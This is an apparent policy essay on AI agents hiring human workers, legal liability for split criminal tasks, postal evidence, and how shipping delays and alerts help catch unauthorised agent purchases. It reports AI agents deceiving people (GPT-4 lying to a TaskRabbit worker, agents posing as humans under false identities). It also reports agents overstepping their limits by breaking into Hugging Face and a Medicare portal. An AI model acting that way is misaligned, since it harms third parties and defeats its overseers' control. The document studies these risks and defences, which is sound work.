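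A few offers sought hundreds of people for trivial tasks, which pulls down the 2.4% rate, so it likely understates the chance that an agent with one errand would find someone. Clients had assigned or partly filled 48 of the 303 offers, about 16%. They had marked another 37 as completed, but 35 of those show no worker hired. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that some clients have applicants do the work as part of applying and then never pay. One of the two researchers followed an Instagram page for such an offer and heard nothing back, though a single trial can't show how common this is.

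The median offer drew 29 applications, and Financial Express' *Beyond the bot* reported early on that the site listed more than 160,000 workers and 81 agents. Recruitment seems to have been the bottleneck for reshipping gangs, but it may be easy for a client who intends to pay. Even so, the work may not get done. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* mentions an early request to collect a registered package from a post office. Gadget Review's *Rent-a-Human* reports that a $40 post office pickup attracted 30 applicants but remained incomplete.

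### The platform since February

By December 2026, RentAHuman advertised more than 787,000 profiles, up from the 539,000 workers it claimed in February. Profiles are a poor measure of activity because creating one takes a few minutes.

YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined a larger set of listings from 31 May. Removing advertisements and similar posts left 779 listings, all but one from RentAHuman. Of these, 676 were labelled as posted by a human, 72 as posted by an agent or bot, and 31 as "other". The 72 came from 20 display names, and nobody had verified any of the labels. Clients had cancelled 404 of the 779. Two rival sites had one listing between them in May and four when YeckehZaare checked again in August.

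The 33% figure for agents' share in February counts offers that came through a programming interface, while the 9% figure for May is based on labels, so the two don't show that agents' share fell. In February, 300 of the 303 offers carried the label "human", including every one that came through the API or MCP.

Liteplo says that people who run or use agents post most of the listings (Pérez Colomé, 2026, in *Hire a human*). In October, for example, a Hungarian artist paid someone $70 to stand in Budapest for two hours with a sign saying that an AI had hired them. Someone in Porto earned €9 for walking in circles outside the city hall for ten minutes, with no reason given.

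About 31% of the May listings required workers to provide something that identified them, and 37% required photographs. About 10% required financial evidence, such as a receipt or an account balance, so some of these tasks may have involved buying things. YeckehZaare counted the types of proof required but not the number of abusive listings, so it is unclear whether abuse has become more or less common. *RentAHuman*, a profile of the company by its investor Y Combinator, listed a team of three in August. A team that small can't read every offer, which makes automatic screening more important.

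### Agents that pose as people

A worker often can't tell whether the client is a person. One MCP account in the February data used three display names, "User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor". An agent can also lie, as GPT-4 did when it told a TaskRabbit worker that it had a vision impairment. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an agent had used false identities with a real person, who refused.

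Mehta and Deshkumar want platforms to show workers whether each offer came through the website, the API or MCP. The client's login method already identifies the channel, so platforms needn't rely on the client to report it. This label would warn workers about some automated clients, but an agent that uses the website would still look like a person.

Workers also need to know who is responsible for the task. A courier who knows only that the client is software has nobody to ask about a suspicious parcel. An honest owner could easily let the platform verify her name, and the courier could then decide whether to trust her.

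### Who is guilty when nobody knows the whole plan?

Suppose an owner tells an agent to make her a lot of money, and it starts a pyramid scheme. It hires one person to register a company, another to book a meeting room and a third to print leaflets. Each job looks harmless. Krook uses a similar example to ask who is guilty if the workers don't know about the scheme.

In English law, which Krook mainly discusses, someone who helps with a crime is guilty only if they know the essential facts that make it a crime. A person who unknowingly carries out the criminal act is an "innocent agent", and the law treats whoever used them as the offender. In one old case, a man gave his wife an apple that she didn't know was poisoned. She gave part of it to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder, but not the wife.

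Splitting a task among strangers therefore doesn't protect a person who planned the crime. If the owner had asked for a pyramid scheme, she would be guilty, and her messages to the agent could be evidence. Guilt is harder to assign when she asked only for money, because neither she nor the developer intended a crime, the workers didn't know about it, and the law doesn't treat software as capable of guilt. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) describes this problem as new, because earlier tools didn't routinely produce instructions that their operators couldn't foresee.

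Krook assesses the liability of the user, the agent, the developer and the worker in each of five scenarios. Of the 20 outcomes, he finds the party clearly liable in one, liable depending on knowledge, intent or negligence in ten, and not liable in nine. This tally makes the liability gap look larger than it is, because five of those nine outcomes are for the agent itself, and an unpunished agent matters little if a responsible person can be punished. A more useful test is whether each scenario has at least one person who can be held to account. By that test, the clearest failure is the scenario in which an agent commits a crime its owner never wanted. When the user is anonymous, someone is legally liable, but the police may not be able to find them.

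One could also object that harm without a guilty person is often an accident, for which the victim can seek compensation. Negligence generally depends on whether someone could have foreseen the kind of harm, not the exact way it came about. An owner who gives an agent a card and a vague goal, and never checks what it does, may be negligent even if she couldn't have predicted the leaflets. Krook accepts that this argument will become stronger as the risks of agents become common knowledge. But a right to compensation is of little use if the owner has no money, and a fraud that an agent plans step by step is not much like an ordinary accident.

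The gap is wider in one respect than Krook suggests. He relies on *Chan Wing-siu*, a 1985 ruling that a person can be guilty of a further crime they foresaw an accomplice might commit. The UK Supreme Court rejected that rule in *R v Jogee* in 2016. Foresight is now only evidence of intent, so if a user asks for a small fraud and suspects that the agent might go further, it is harder to convict the user of the further crime.

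Krook proposes holding users and workers strictly liable for commonly known risks, so they could be guilty without intending any harm. He compares an agent's owner to the keeper of a dangerous animal. This has some merit for owners, who choose to run the agent and can limit its money and tools. It is much harder to defend for workers, who usually know the least. Someone who earns $10 for photographing a building has no practical way to find out who wants the picture. Krook also considers a narrower duty, which seems fairer, to take reasonable care over suspicious requests, such as a request to accept a huge transfer of money. Workers who deliberately avoid asking questions may already be liable.

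Krook's proposals focus on users, developers and workers, but the platform is often better placed to notice a split task because it can see everything an account has posted. Platforms have tried to avoid this responsibility. Taskrabbit's *Global Terms of Service*, for example, disclaim control over the legality of tasks and any liability for agreements between clients and workers. A client can also spread tasks across several platforms, so even a careful platform may see only part of the plan.

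### A pair of hands and a witness

A worker hired by an AI agent has a face, a home address and identity documents, so checks that would stop software may not stop the order. But showing her own passport at a post office doesn't prove that she may collect someone else's parcel. A supplier of hazardous chemicals will also ask where she works and what the product is for, and someone hired for an afternoon will struggle to answer.

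A worker hired online may refuse the task. Splitting a task makes each part look more innocent, but it gives more people a chance to refuse or report it. Suppose, as a hypothetical figure, that a worker who saw the whole plan would refuse half the time. Dividing the plan among five workers who decide independently would lower the chance of a refusal only if each refused less than about 13% of the time, since 0.87^5 ≈ 50%. Workers probably refuse ordinary errands, such as booking a room, far less often than that, so splitting probably does reduce the risk of refusal.

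After a crime, though, five people rather than one have messages from the client. Krook suggests that these messages could show whether the agent was following its owner's instructions, which may be impossible to establish any other way. He also warns that if the user is anonymous, the workers may be the only people the police can identify, which gives the authorities a strong incentive to hold them responsible. Innocent workers who expect to be blamed have less reason to come forward. Clearly protecting workers who promptly report suspicious tasks would make them more useful as witnesses than holding them strictly liable.

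## Postal and courier records as evidence

Someone who collects a parcel for an AI agent can tell investigators about it afterwards. Postal and courier records provide evidence even if nobody is willing to talk. They can show where the parcel went, who paid the postage and sometimes who received it, but not whether a person or software ordered the contents.

### What one parcel leaves behind

Suppose a shop mails the $400 laptop through the US Postal Service. The shop buys a label, staff and machines scan the parcel along the way, and a postal worker records the delivery. The USPS tracking system stores the recipient's name and address, the date and time of delivery, and an image of the signature if there is one. USPS's *Part I. General Systems* lists a separate set of records on postage customers and their transactions. These can connect parcels with different sender names if their labels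 came from one account.

| Record | Who holds it | How long | What US investigators usually need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside of the parcel, recorded on request | Postal Inspection Service | 8 years | A mail cover, which needs no judge |
| Routine images of mail | Postal Service | Up to 3 or 7 days, depending on the system | A mail cover |
| Delivery confirmation | Postal Service | Up to 1 year, or 2 years for special services | A subpoena or formal request |
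| Postage account | Postal Service or a company that sells labels | Varies | A subpoena or formal request |
| Private courier's scans and signature | The courier | The courier decides | A subpoena |
| Counter or locker video | Post office, shop or locker operator | Often only days or weeks | The owner's consent or a subpoena |
| Customs declaration | Customs and the importer | Importers generally keep records for 5 years | A request to customs, or a summons |
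| Contents of a sealed parcel in the mail | Postal Service, until delivery | Until delivery | A federal search warrant |

The shortest retention periods matter most when an investigation starts late. USPS keeps images of mail in its tracking system for up to three days. Informed Delivery, which shows customers pictures of their incoming letters, keeps them for up to seven days, according to USPS. If a supplier reports a suspicious order two months after delivery, the images will be gone and the locker's operator will probably have overwritten its video. The delivery confirmation should still exist, so the investigator can learn when the parcel arrived but may not be able to see who picked it up.

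### Mail covers, subpoenas and warrants

A mail cover is a record of what is on the outside of someone's mail, made without that person's consent. Under the federal regulation *39 CFR Part 233*, any US law enforcement agency can ask for one in writing. The request must give reasonable grounds to believe that the cover is necessary to protect national security, find a fugitive, investigate a crime that carries more than a year in prison, or identify property the government can confiscate. The chief postal inspector or a delegate decides. In an emergency, the agency can ask orally and confirm the request within three days.

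Most mail covers last 30 days. An agency can renew them, but only headquarters can extend one beyond 120 consecutive days. A cover must exclude mail between the subject and their known lawyer, and it normally ends when prosecutors bring charges. Defendants can obtain the data through the court's usual disclosure process.

Mail covers, which record the outside of a person's mail, don't require a judge's approval, because the Supreme Court's 1878 ruling in *Ex parte Jackson* protects what is inside sealed mail and postal workers have to read the outside to deliver it. In May 2023 eight senators argued that a federal judge should approve each cover except in emergencies (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2023). They cited *Carpenter v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court restricted warrantless access to records of where a mobile phone has been. Barksdale (2023), then the chief postal inspector,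 refused, replying that knowing a parcel's origin and destination is very different from knowing where a person was every minute for years.

This distinction is reasonable for a single parcel but weaker for months of mail, which can show which doctor, church and creditors someone deals with.

Harwell reports in *Law enforcement is spying on thousands of Americans’ mail, records show* that agencies have made about 6,700 requests a year for postal records since 2015, and that inspectors approved 97% of them. Wyden calls this a rubber stamp. The approval rate alone doesn't show whether he is right, because judges also approve nearly all wiretap applications, and agencies might submit only the requests they expect to succeed.

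Inspectors also recorded about 35,000 items of mail a year, or roughly one in three million of the more than 100 billion items the Postal Service delivers annually. USPS OIG's *Postal Inspection Service Mail Covers Program* (2014) reports about 49,000 mail covers for the 2013 fiscal year, many more than in the newer data. The older figure may include recording by inspectors that is counted separately in the newer data, in which case little has changed.

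Investigators need a federal search warrant to open sealed mail, unless they suspect it contains something immediately dangerous, such as explosives. Priority Mail counts as sealed. The Postal Service's cheaper ground service counts as sealed at retail prices but unsealed at the commercial prices that many shops pay. Postal employees may open an unsealed parcel only to check that it has the right postage and that the law allows it in the mail.

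Customs officers have more freedom with mail from abroad. They can open some sealed international mail without a warrant if they have "reasonable cause to suspect" that it contains goods or contraband. According to a copy of the rules on CustomsMobile, a dog's alert to a tray of mail doesn't justify opening everything in it, so officers have to examine the items one by one.

The constitutional limits on searches apply to the government, not to private couriers. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), Federal Express employees opened a damaged package, found white powder and called the authorities. The Supreme Court held that federal agents didn't need a warrant to look again at what the employees had already found, or to test it. If the courier hasn't opened a package, agents generally need a warrant to open it, as they would for sealed mail.

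### From parcels to a person

Darknet markets are websites that people reach through software that hides their location. Buyers usually pay in cryptocurrency, and sellers mostly ship illegal drugs by ordinary mail. The markets hide names fairly well, but sellers still have to send a parcel for every sale.

In November 2026, police in 14 countries announced the results of Operation TorNado, a long campaign against darknet sellers and buyers. One case concerns BarbaraWhite, a seller of counterfeit painkillers. Legal Reader's *International Dark Web Operation Results in 354 Arrests* reports that investigators used lab tests, undercover purchases and surveillance to link two brothers in Florida to more than 1,000 packages sent to 49 states. Both men face charges, but neither has been convicted.

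An undercover purchase shows that a parcel came from the online seller, a lab test shows what was in it, and surveillance can show who prepared or posted it. If all the labels trace back to one account or one counter, postage and tracking records can extend the case from the few parcels that investigators bought to the hundreds they never saw. That extension is an inference, and the defence can argue that some of those parcels held legal goods.

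Prosecutors often depend on this inference. In a Massachusetts case that didn't involve a darknet market, charging documents attribute more than 260 UPS packages to one group. Boston 25 News' *Mass., NH residents indicted for shipping cocaine, fentanyl from California to Massachusetts* says investigators seized only several of them, which held about 12 kilograms of cocaine and a kilogram of fentanyl.

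The prosecution of Ross Ulbricht, who ran the darknet site Silk Road, shows how little one parcel may reveal. In July 2013, US customs officers opened a package from Canada during a routine check and found nine fake identity documents with different names but the same man's photograph. Agents went to the San Francisco address on the label and met Ulbricht, the man in the photograph. They left without knowing that he ran Silk Road, although, according to the criminal complaint, he told them that, hypothetically, anyone could buy such documents there.

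The parcel correctly identified Ulbricht's face and address three months before his arrest, but it did not link him to his online account. That link came from other evidence. An investigator found early posts promoting Silk Road by a user who had elsewhere given Ulbricht's email address. When agents arrested Ulbricht in October 2013, his laptop was logged in to the site as its administrator. A jury convicted him in 2015, and President Trump pardoned him ten years later.

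### Controlled deliveries

In a controlled delivery, investigators let a parcel they know about reach its destination and watch who takes it. They may first replace the contents with something harmless.

In December 2014, Cheng Le, a New Yorker, tried to buy the poison ricin on a darknet market from an undercover FBI agent. Le gave the address of a UPS store in Manhattan and the name of a Texan who had lost his wallet the year before and had never been to New York. FBI agents watched Le visit the store, then sent a parcel there containing a sham toxin.

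Le picked it up. Midpage's *United States v. Le* (2018) reports that agents then searched his home under a warrant and found the sham items and a laptop logged in to his darknet accounts. A jury convicted him of identity theft, postal fraud and trying to obtain a toxin for use as a weapon, according to the Department of Justice's *New York Man Convicted In Manhattan Federal Court*. He was sentenced to 16 years in prison, according to the Department's *New York Man Sentenced In Manhattan Federal Court* (2016), and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2018.

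The label alone would have led investigators to the wrong man, but it showed them where to watch. They then identified the person who collected the parcel and used the laptop to link that person to the order. The FBI already knew what the buyer had asked for because it was also the seller.

In a Florida case from October 2026, a dog alerted to a parcel at a post office, inspectors opened it under a warrant, and deputies watched a man carry it into his house the next day. FOX 13 News' *Florida man accused of having over 1 kilo of ‘Dark Web’ meth* reports that, according to deputies, he then admitted ordering about a kilogram of methamphetamine. He has been charged but not convicted. Without the alleged admission, investigators would have needed evidence from his devices or payments to show that he knew what the parcel contained.

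Accepting a parcel is weak evidence that the recipient knew what was in it. In 2008, police in Maryland delivered a package of marijuana to the home of Cheye Calvo, a small-town mayor. It was addressed to his wife. Officers stormed the house and shot the couple's two dogs, but Calvo and his wife were innocent. Smugglers had been sending drugs to the addresses of people who knew nothing about the shipments. If police had compared the parcel with messages, payments or earlier deliveries before the raid, they might have spared the family.

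### How many parcels lead to a case?

Operation RapTor, announced in May 2025, led to 270 arrests in ten countries, according to the Department of Justice's *Law Enforcement Seize Record Amounts of Illegal Drugs*. ICE, the US immigration and customs agency, reports seizures of more than $200 million and over two tonnes of drugs. TorNado led to 354 arrests and the seizure of 5.7 tonnes of drugs and $234 million in cash and cryptocurrency, according to King (2026), *Map shows global dark web crackdown as FBI announces arrests*. TorNado ran for about 18 months, so its larger totals don't prove that detection improved.

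Many of these investigations began with a marketplace's data rather than a parcel. Police used information from earlier takedowns to find people who had traded on the sites. All five marketplaces that Operation TorNado concentrated on were already offline, according to Help Net Security's *354 dark web vendors and buyers arrested in Operation TorNado* (2026). Finland made one arrest but questioned people 159 times. A seized server can therefore identify a buyer long after the Postal Service has deleted its mail images, leaving investigators to rely on records that last longer.

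Some cases began with parcels. One Australian investigation started when US authorities noticed suspicious drug imports. Officers intercepted about 35,000 LSD tabs in the mail and later seized roughly 750,000 more, according to dpa-AFX's *354 Dark Web Drug Traffickers Arrested In Global Operation*. Australian police charged two people.

Seizing parcels is also easier than finding the people behind them. According to 10News' *Police seize more than 450 packages of narcotics destined nationwide, arrest 4* (2026), police and postal inspectors in San Diego intercepted more than 450 drug parcels in autumn 2026 and arrested four people. A few senders may have mailed many parcels each, so the small number of arrests doesn't mean that most senders escaped.

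None of these figures gives an interception rate, because nobody knows how many drug parcels got through. Prosecutions are an especially poor guide because they show only what the records can do when a case succeeds. Failed investigations mostly don't become public, and no one examines the great majority of parcels. Research on sellers doesn't provide the rate either. David Décary-Hétu, Masarah Paquet-Clouston and Judith Aldridge (2016) used data from Silk Road to study which sellers were willing to ship abroad, which measures how sellers judged the risk, and they could have been wrong.

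Even a very low rate affects people differently depending on how much they ship. Suppose, to invent a figure, that officers intercept one drug parcel in 1,000. For a seller who mails 1,000 parcels, the chance of losing at least one is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

For someone who orders once, it is 0.1%. Postal evidence therefore builds up against a business, but a single purchase may leave nothing that anyone has a reason to look at. This is a serious weakness for dangerous goods, since one parcel may be all the buyer needs. It makes a supplier's report of a suspicious order more valuable, because investigators then know which parcel to look for.

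Records held abroad take longer to obtain because US investigators usually have to ask a foreign government to collect them under a mutual legal assistance treaty. In 2013 a White House review group found that foreign governments' requests to the US took about ten months on average. Locker operators rarely keep video that long unless someone asks them early on to preserve it.

Close cooperation can make up for some of this. FOX LA's *LA to DC pipeline* (2026) describes a US case against a drug ring with South Korean suppliers, in which investigators worked from an international parcel to a local distributor and then to the wider organisation. South Korean authorities arrested five people and seized 1.5 tonnes of one chemical. The indictment covers more than three years of activity.

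### Was it the owner or her agent?

If an agent orders a $400 laptop, the postal records are the same as if the agent's owner had ordered it herself. The label has her name and address, the card is hers, and she signs at the door.

To link the order to an agent, an investigator needs logs from somewhere else.

| Log | Who holds it | What it can show | What ties it to the parcel |
|---|---|---|---|
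| Conversation and actions | Model provider | What the user asked for and what the agent did | The time and the shop's order number |
| Account and checkout | Shop or agent platform | Which account and software placed the order | The order and tracking numbers |
| Settings and local history | Principal | Spending limits and standing instructions | A saved order confirmation |

The order number is the most useful link between a parcel and the instruction to buy it. The shop's records connect the order number to a tracking number, and the agent received the order number when the purchase went through. If the provider's log also contains it, the investigator can trace the parcel back to the instruction. Without it, matching times may be enough to identify an unusual order, but not one of the thousands that a busy shop receives in an afternoon.

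Providers don't keep these logs for investigators, and their retention periods differ. Some businesses arrange for the provider to store nothing. If the owner runs a model on her own computer, the only full record may be on that computer, which investigators will normally need a warrant to search.

Under the US Stored Communications Act of 1986, investigators can use a subpoena to get basic details from a provider, such as a customer's name and payment method, but they generally need a warrant for the content of stored communications. How the act applies to conversations with software isn't fully settled, although large AI companies generally ask for a warrant before they release one. An EU regulation that has applied since August 2026 lets authorities in one member state order many online services in another to produce data within ten days. It doesn't cover parcel carriers, so an EU investigator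 might get a chat log from another member state faster than a delivery signature.

In October 2025, prosecutors cited a man's exchanges with ChatGPT when they charged him with starting the Palisades fire in Los Angeles. He hadn't used an agent to buy anything, but the same kind of record could show what an owner told an agent to order.

For a delegated purchase, the agent's log mostly matters in disputes over money. In a case of human misuse, it could be the strongest evidence available, because a written request for dangerous goods shows intent far more clearly than a parcel does. If the agent acted outside its instructions, the log may be the only evidence that clears its owner, and she may lose her defence if she deletes it. She paid for the goods and they came to her house, so to a postal inspector she looks much like a guilty buyer.

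Logs can also be misleading. A log identifies an account, but someone other than its owner may have typed the request, so investigators still need evidence of who was at the keyboard, as they did with the laptops of Le and Ulbricht. An owner could also give the harmful instruction in one conversation and present a harmless one from another account. If hidden instructions on a web page changed the agent's behaviour, investigators can find them in the log only if it includes the page's text. A log of only the agent's actions would show an order that nobody requested, but not why the agent placed it.

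## Shipping time as a chance to detect and stop an order

Postal records and agents' logs can help investigators find a buyer, but often only after the buyer has the goods. Before the goods arrive, someone who notices a bad order may still be able to stop it. The detection window is the time between placing an order and receiving the goods. It can be a few hours for a phone charger and several months for a custom-built machine.

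### Who can stop an order on its way

Suppose an agent buys a $400 laptop when its owner only asked it to compare prices. The owner has several chances to stop the order, and other people have some too.

| Stage | Who can stop the order | How | What limits them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop's review | The shop, the card issuer, or the owner by asking the shop | Cancelling the order or declining the payment | Software approves most orders within seconds |
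| Packing | The shop | Pulling the item before it leaves | A large warehouse may pack it within an hour or two |
| Transport | The sender, through the carrier | Recalling or redirecting the parcel | The carrier may not find the parcel in time |
| Customs, for imports | Customs officers | Holding, refusing or seizing the parcel | They look for illegal goods, not unwanted ones |
| Delivery | The recipient or the driver | Refusing the parcel, or withholding it after a failed age check | The recipient may want the goods |

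Cancelling is easiest before packing, when the shop usually hasn't collected the money yet.

Once the parcel has left, the owner generally needs the shop's help, because carriers take instructions mainly from the sender. The US Postal Service, for example, lets a sender pay to have a domestic parcel returned or held at a post office if it isn't already out for delivery. This can fail because a postal worker has to find the parcel and pull it out. The owner can also refuse the laptop at the door, but refusal won't stop a delivery of hazardous goods if the person at the door is the one who wanted them.

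Officials can sometimes gain more time to detect and stop an order by holding the parcel. In *United States v. Van Leeuwen* (1970), the Supreme Court upheld a 29-hour hold on two parcels while officers gathered evidence and obtained a warrant. US customs officers generally have five working days after they receive goods for examination to release or detain them. If an express parcel would otherwise take three days to arrive, a five-day customs hold can more than double the time available to stop it.

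### How many bad orders do shops catch before dispatch?

At online shops, software typically scores each order, and an employee reviews the doubtful ones before the warehouse ships them. The employee might compare the delivery address with earlier orders or phone the customer. These checks can catch a thief using a stolen card, but they probably won't catch an order for a laptop the customer didn't want.

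No reliable public figure seems to exist for the share of fraudulent orders that shops catch before dispatch. Payment companies survey merchants about how many orders they refuse or review by hand, but a refusal doesn't prove that the order was fraudulent. Suppose a shop refuses 30 of 1,000 orders and later receives five chargebacks for fraud. Its records don't show how many of the refused orders were fraudulent. If all 30 were, the shop caught 30 of 35 fraudulent orders, or 86%. If only five were, it caught half of the fraud and turned away 25 honest customers.

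A shop could estimate how many of the orders it refuses are fraudulent by accepting a small random sample of them and counting the chargebacks. It can afford the losses on $20 headphones. Doing this with hazardous chemicals would be too dangerous, so covert tests like those of the US Government Accountability Office are a better way to measure how well suppliers screen those orders.

### Customs data and the end of the $800 exemption

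Customs officers need useful information about an imported parcel before they release it. Until August 2025, goods worth $800 or less could enter the US duty-free under the "de minimis" exemption. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Indefinite Suspension of the De Minimis Exemption for Merchandise* (2026) reports that the number of these shipments rose from 139 million in 2015 to over 1.36 billion in the 2024 fiscal year, or about 3.7 million a day. Many entered on a transport document that often didn't adequately identify the sender, the recipient or even the goods.

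Some of the data also came too late. Under a voluntary electronic system that began in 2019, importers could file up to 15 days after the goods arrived. By then many parcels had presumably reached their buyers, so the data could help to trace an order but not to stop it. In 2024 the agency began requiring the data by the time of arrival.

Since 2018, the US has required basic details about commercial air cargo before it is loaded, and officials can order a parcel kept off the flight. This check is mainly meant to find bombs.

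The $800 exemption ended for goods from all countries on 29 August 2025, according to U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Suspension of Duty-Free De Minimis Treatment for All Countries* (2025). Parcels sent by courier now need an ordinary customs entry. For mail, U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Indefinite Suspension of the De Minimis Exemption for Mail Shipments* (2026) created a new entry process for many goods worth up to $2,500, starting on 24 July 2026.

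Supply Chain Dive reports that another electronic test for mail opened on 22 September. Importers and brokers in the test submit recipient details and the postal tracking number, according to U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *CBP modernizes low-value shipment processing*. In October the agency proposed a new type of electronic entry for mail and an additional piece of data from carriers. Comments are due by 7 December, according to NoticeWatch's *Low-Value Shipments* (2026).

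U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) is also considering earlier filing deadlines and a requirement to name the online marketplace and the final recipient, according to Mondaq's *CBP Wants Your Foreign Export Documents* (2026). These changes would help most with stopping orders in time, but consultation on them is at an early stage.

The exemption is unlikely to return for long. NDTV Profit's *US Court Backs Trump's Move To End Duty-Free Treatment For Low-Value Imports* (2026) reports that a trade court upheld its removal in August 2026, and that Congress had already scheduled it to end in July 2027.

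It is less clear how many more bad orders customs will stop. An official says in the agency's press release that more data will let officers intercept risky shipments "with greater precision", but the release gives no figures. The agency also says the volume of low-value shipments has not fallen, so officers must still sort through a huge number of parcels.

Better data won't reveal that an agent ordered a laptop without permission, because the laptop is legal. Charging duty may be more useful, because a courier that asks the agent's owner to pay it before delivery also tells her that a parcel is coming. Some shops include the duty in the price, in which case she won't get this warning.

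### A model of detection before delivery

Let m be the average time it takes someone to notice a bad order, and T the time until delivery. Suppose that the chance of noticing is the same at every moment, a constant rate of 1/m. The chance that nobody has noticed the order by time T is then e^(−T/m), so the chance of detection before delivery is

P = 1 − e^(−T/m)

The table compares average detection times of one week and one day. Its delivery times are typical examples, and actual times vary widely.

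| Order | Time to delivery | Detected in time if m = 7 days | Detected in time if m = 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-day retail | 6 hours | 4% | 22% |
| Next-day delivery | 1 day | 13% | 63% |
| Two-day delivery | 2 days | 25% | 86% |
| Standard parcel | 5 days | 51% | 99% |
| Import by post, or an item made to order | 21 days | 95% | Over 99% |

The chance of catching an order before delivery depends only on the ratio of the delivery time T to the detection time m. Halving the detection time therefore helps exactly as much as doubling the delivery time, and it doesn't make honest customers wait longer.

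The model's most serious omission is that some orders are never noticed at all. If people would eventually notice only a fraction q of bad orders, the formula becomes

P = q × (1 − e^(−T/m))

If q is 40%, the chance of catching an order that takes 21 days falls from 95% to 38%. A longer delay could not raise it above 40%.

Noticing an order isn't the same as stopping it either. Suppose that a carrier needs a day to recall a parcel and succeeds 80% of the time, and that people would eventually notice half of all bad orders. For a five-day parcel and an m of seven days, someone must notice within four days, which gives

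0.5 × 0.8 × (1 − e^(−4/7)) ≈ 17%

This is a third of the 51% in the table. These inputs are invented, but they show how optimistic the simple formula can be.

The constant rate is also unrealistic. An owner is most likely to notice a purchase when the confirmation email arrives or when she reads her card statement. If she misses the email, another week of shipping may only slightly increase the chance that she notices the order in time to stop it.

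She will also probably notice when an unexpected laptop arrives at her home. That is often early enough for ordinary goods, because she can send them back. Stopping the order before delivery matters much more for goods that someone could use to cause harm as soon as they arrive.

### How long people took to notice agents' actions in 2026

Two incidents in 2026 show how long it can take to notice that an agent has done something unauthorised, though both were digital and involved no purchases or parcels. In one, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the other, an OpenAI agent gained access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

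| Incident | Event | Date | Days since access began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Agents compromise its production systems | 11–13 July | 0–2 |
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face discloses an attack | 16 July | 5 |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own systems | 19 July | 8 |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI links the attack to its agents | 20 July | 9 |
| Medicare | An agent gains access | 19 June | 0 |
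| Medicare | OpenAI has recorded the incident internally | By 12 August | 54 |
| Medicare | OpenAI emails the Australian agency responsible | 10 September | 83 |
| Medicare | The agency's security team sees the email | 11 September | 84 |

The Hugging Face dates come from an OpenAI technical report. Fortune (2026) dates the start of the attack to 9 July, which would make the delay two days longer. On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI did not yet realise that its own agents were responsible. If the agents had ordered a standard parcel on 11 July, it would probably have arrived before OpenAI found out.

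Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. A shop may similarly notice an odd order before the agent's owner does, so it helps if the shop can easily contact her.

In the Medicare case, even an order that took three weeks to import would have arrived long before anyone is known to have noticed the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates in Australian time; in US time, the access took place on 18 June. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing past agent activity. Australia's prime minister said an investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

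Two incidents can't establish a typical value of m, and both are known only because someone eventually noticed them. If 54 days were the average, the model would give a 9% chance of detection within five days and 32% within 21. An unauthorised purchase may be easier to spot, because it leaves a payment, a confirmation and usually a parcel. But OpenAI had security staff and monitoring software, which most owners of shopping agents don't have.

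Detection alone isn't enough, as in the case of an earlier alert. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. Staff investigated and connected the activity to an evaluation, but advised that there was no need to stop the run. After a second alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the affected system offline. It resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within days.

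### Alerts, order logs, approvals and holds

Spending alerts are probably the easiest way to detect an unwanted order sooner. Many banks can message a cardholder after every payment. An agent that manages its owner's inbox might archive the shop's confirmation with the rest of her email, so the bank's alert should go somewhere the agent can't delete or archive it. The alert normally gives the merchant and the amount but not the product, so it won't show that the agent bought the wrong laptop at the right price.

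An order log can fill that gap by listing each product next to the instruction that led to it. How well this works depends on how often someone reads the log. If the owner reads it every d days, orders come at random times and delivery takes T days, the chance that she sees an order before delivery is T/d, up to 100%. With a weekly review, she would see 14% of next-day orders and 71% of five-day orders before delivery. With a daily review, she would see all of them, though perhaps too late to recall a next-day parcel.

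Reviews can also happen late. Australia's security team found OpenAI's email almost 36 hours after OpenAI sent it, during what Information Age calls a "daily sweep" of the inbox.

Reading the log regularly also reveals patterns across orders. The café agent Mona placed ten orders with one supplier over two days. If the orders were evenly spaced, someone who read the log each evening could have stepped in after about five.

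If the owner has to approve purchases above a limit, those orders can't go ahead until she answers, so this check works even for same-day delivery. A limit of $100 would have stopped the $400 laptop. As with signed mandates, the owner also needs a limit on total spending, and approval requests should be rare enough that she still reads them. The system should treat silence as a refusal, because otherwise an order placed at night would go ahead while she was asleep.

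Shops can put a hold on the first order from a new customer or to a new address. If the mean time to detection, m, is seven days, adding two days to a next-day delivery raises the chance of detection before delivery from 13% to 35%. The hold is more useful if an employee uses the time to check the order. Since October 2024, UK law has similarly let payment firms delay a suspicious transfer by up to 72 hours while they investigate.

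A hold on every first order would annoy many honest customers, so it makes most sense for expensive or risky goods. The shop should also include the hold in its delivery estimate. US rules require online sellers to ship within the time they advertise, or within 30 days if they give none, and to offer a refund if they can't.

### Fast delivery, patient agents and unread alerts

Shops compete on delivery speed, so the window for detecting and stopping an order is shrinking. In the model, if detection takes a week on average, an order delivered in six hours has only a 4% chance of being noticed in time. Stopping such orders therefore depends almost entirely on checks before dispatch.

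Delay is a weaker objection to checks on some of the goods that matter most. DNA suppliers make DNA to order, and large AI servers can have long lead times. A supplier can investigate the customer while it prepares the goods, so a two-day check needn't delay an honest customer.

Slow delivery may put off a person who wants something tonight, but it hinders an agent very little, because an agent can also order weeks before the goods are needed. A longer wait does give people more time to notice the order. With an m of seven days, an order that has so far gone unnoticed has a 63% chance of being noticed in each additional week. A long delivery may also require the buyer to answer a customs question or pay a bill, and an agent whose task ended on the day of the order may not be running to do so.

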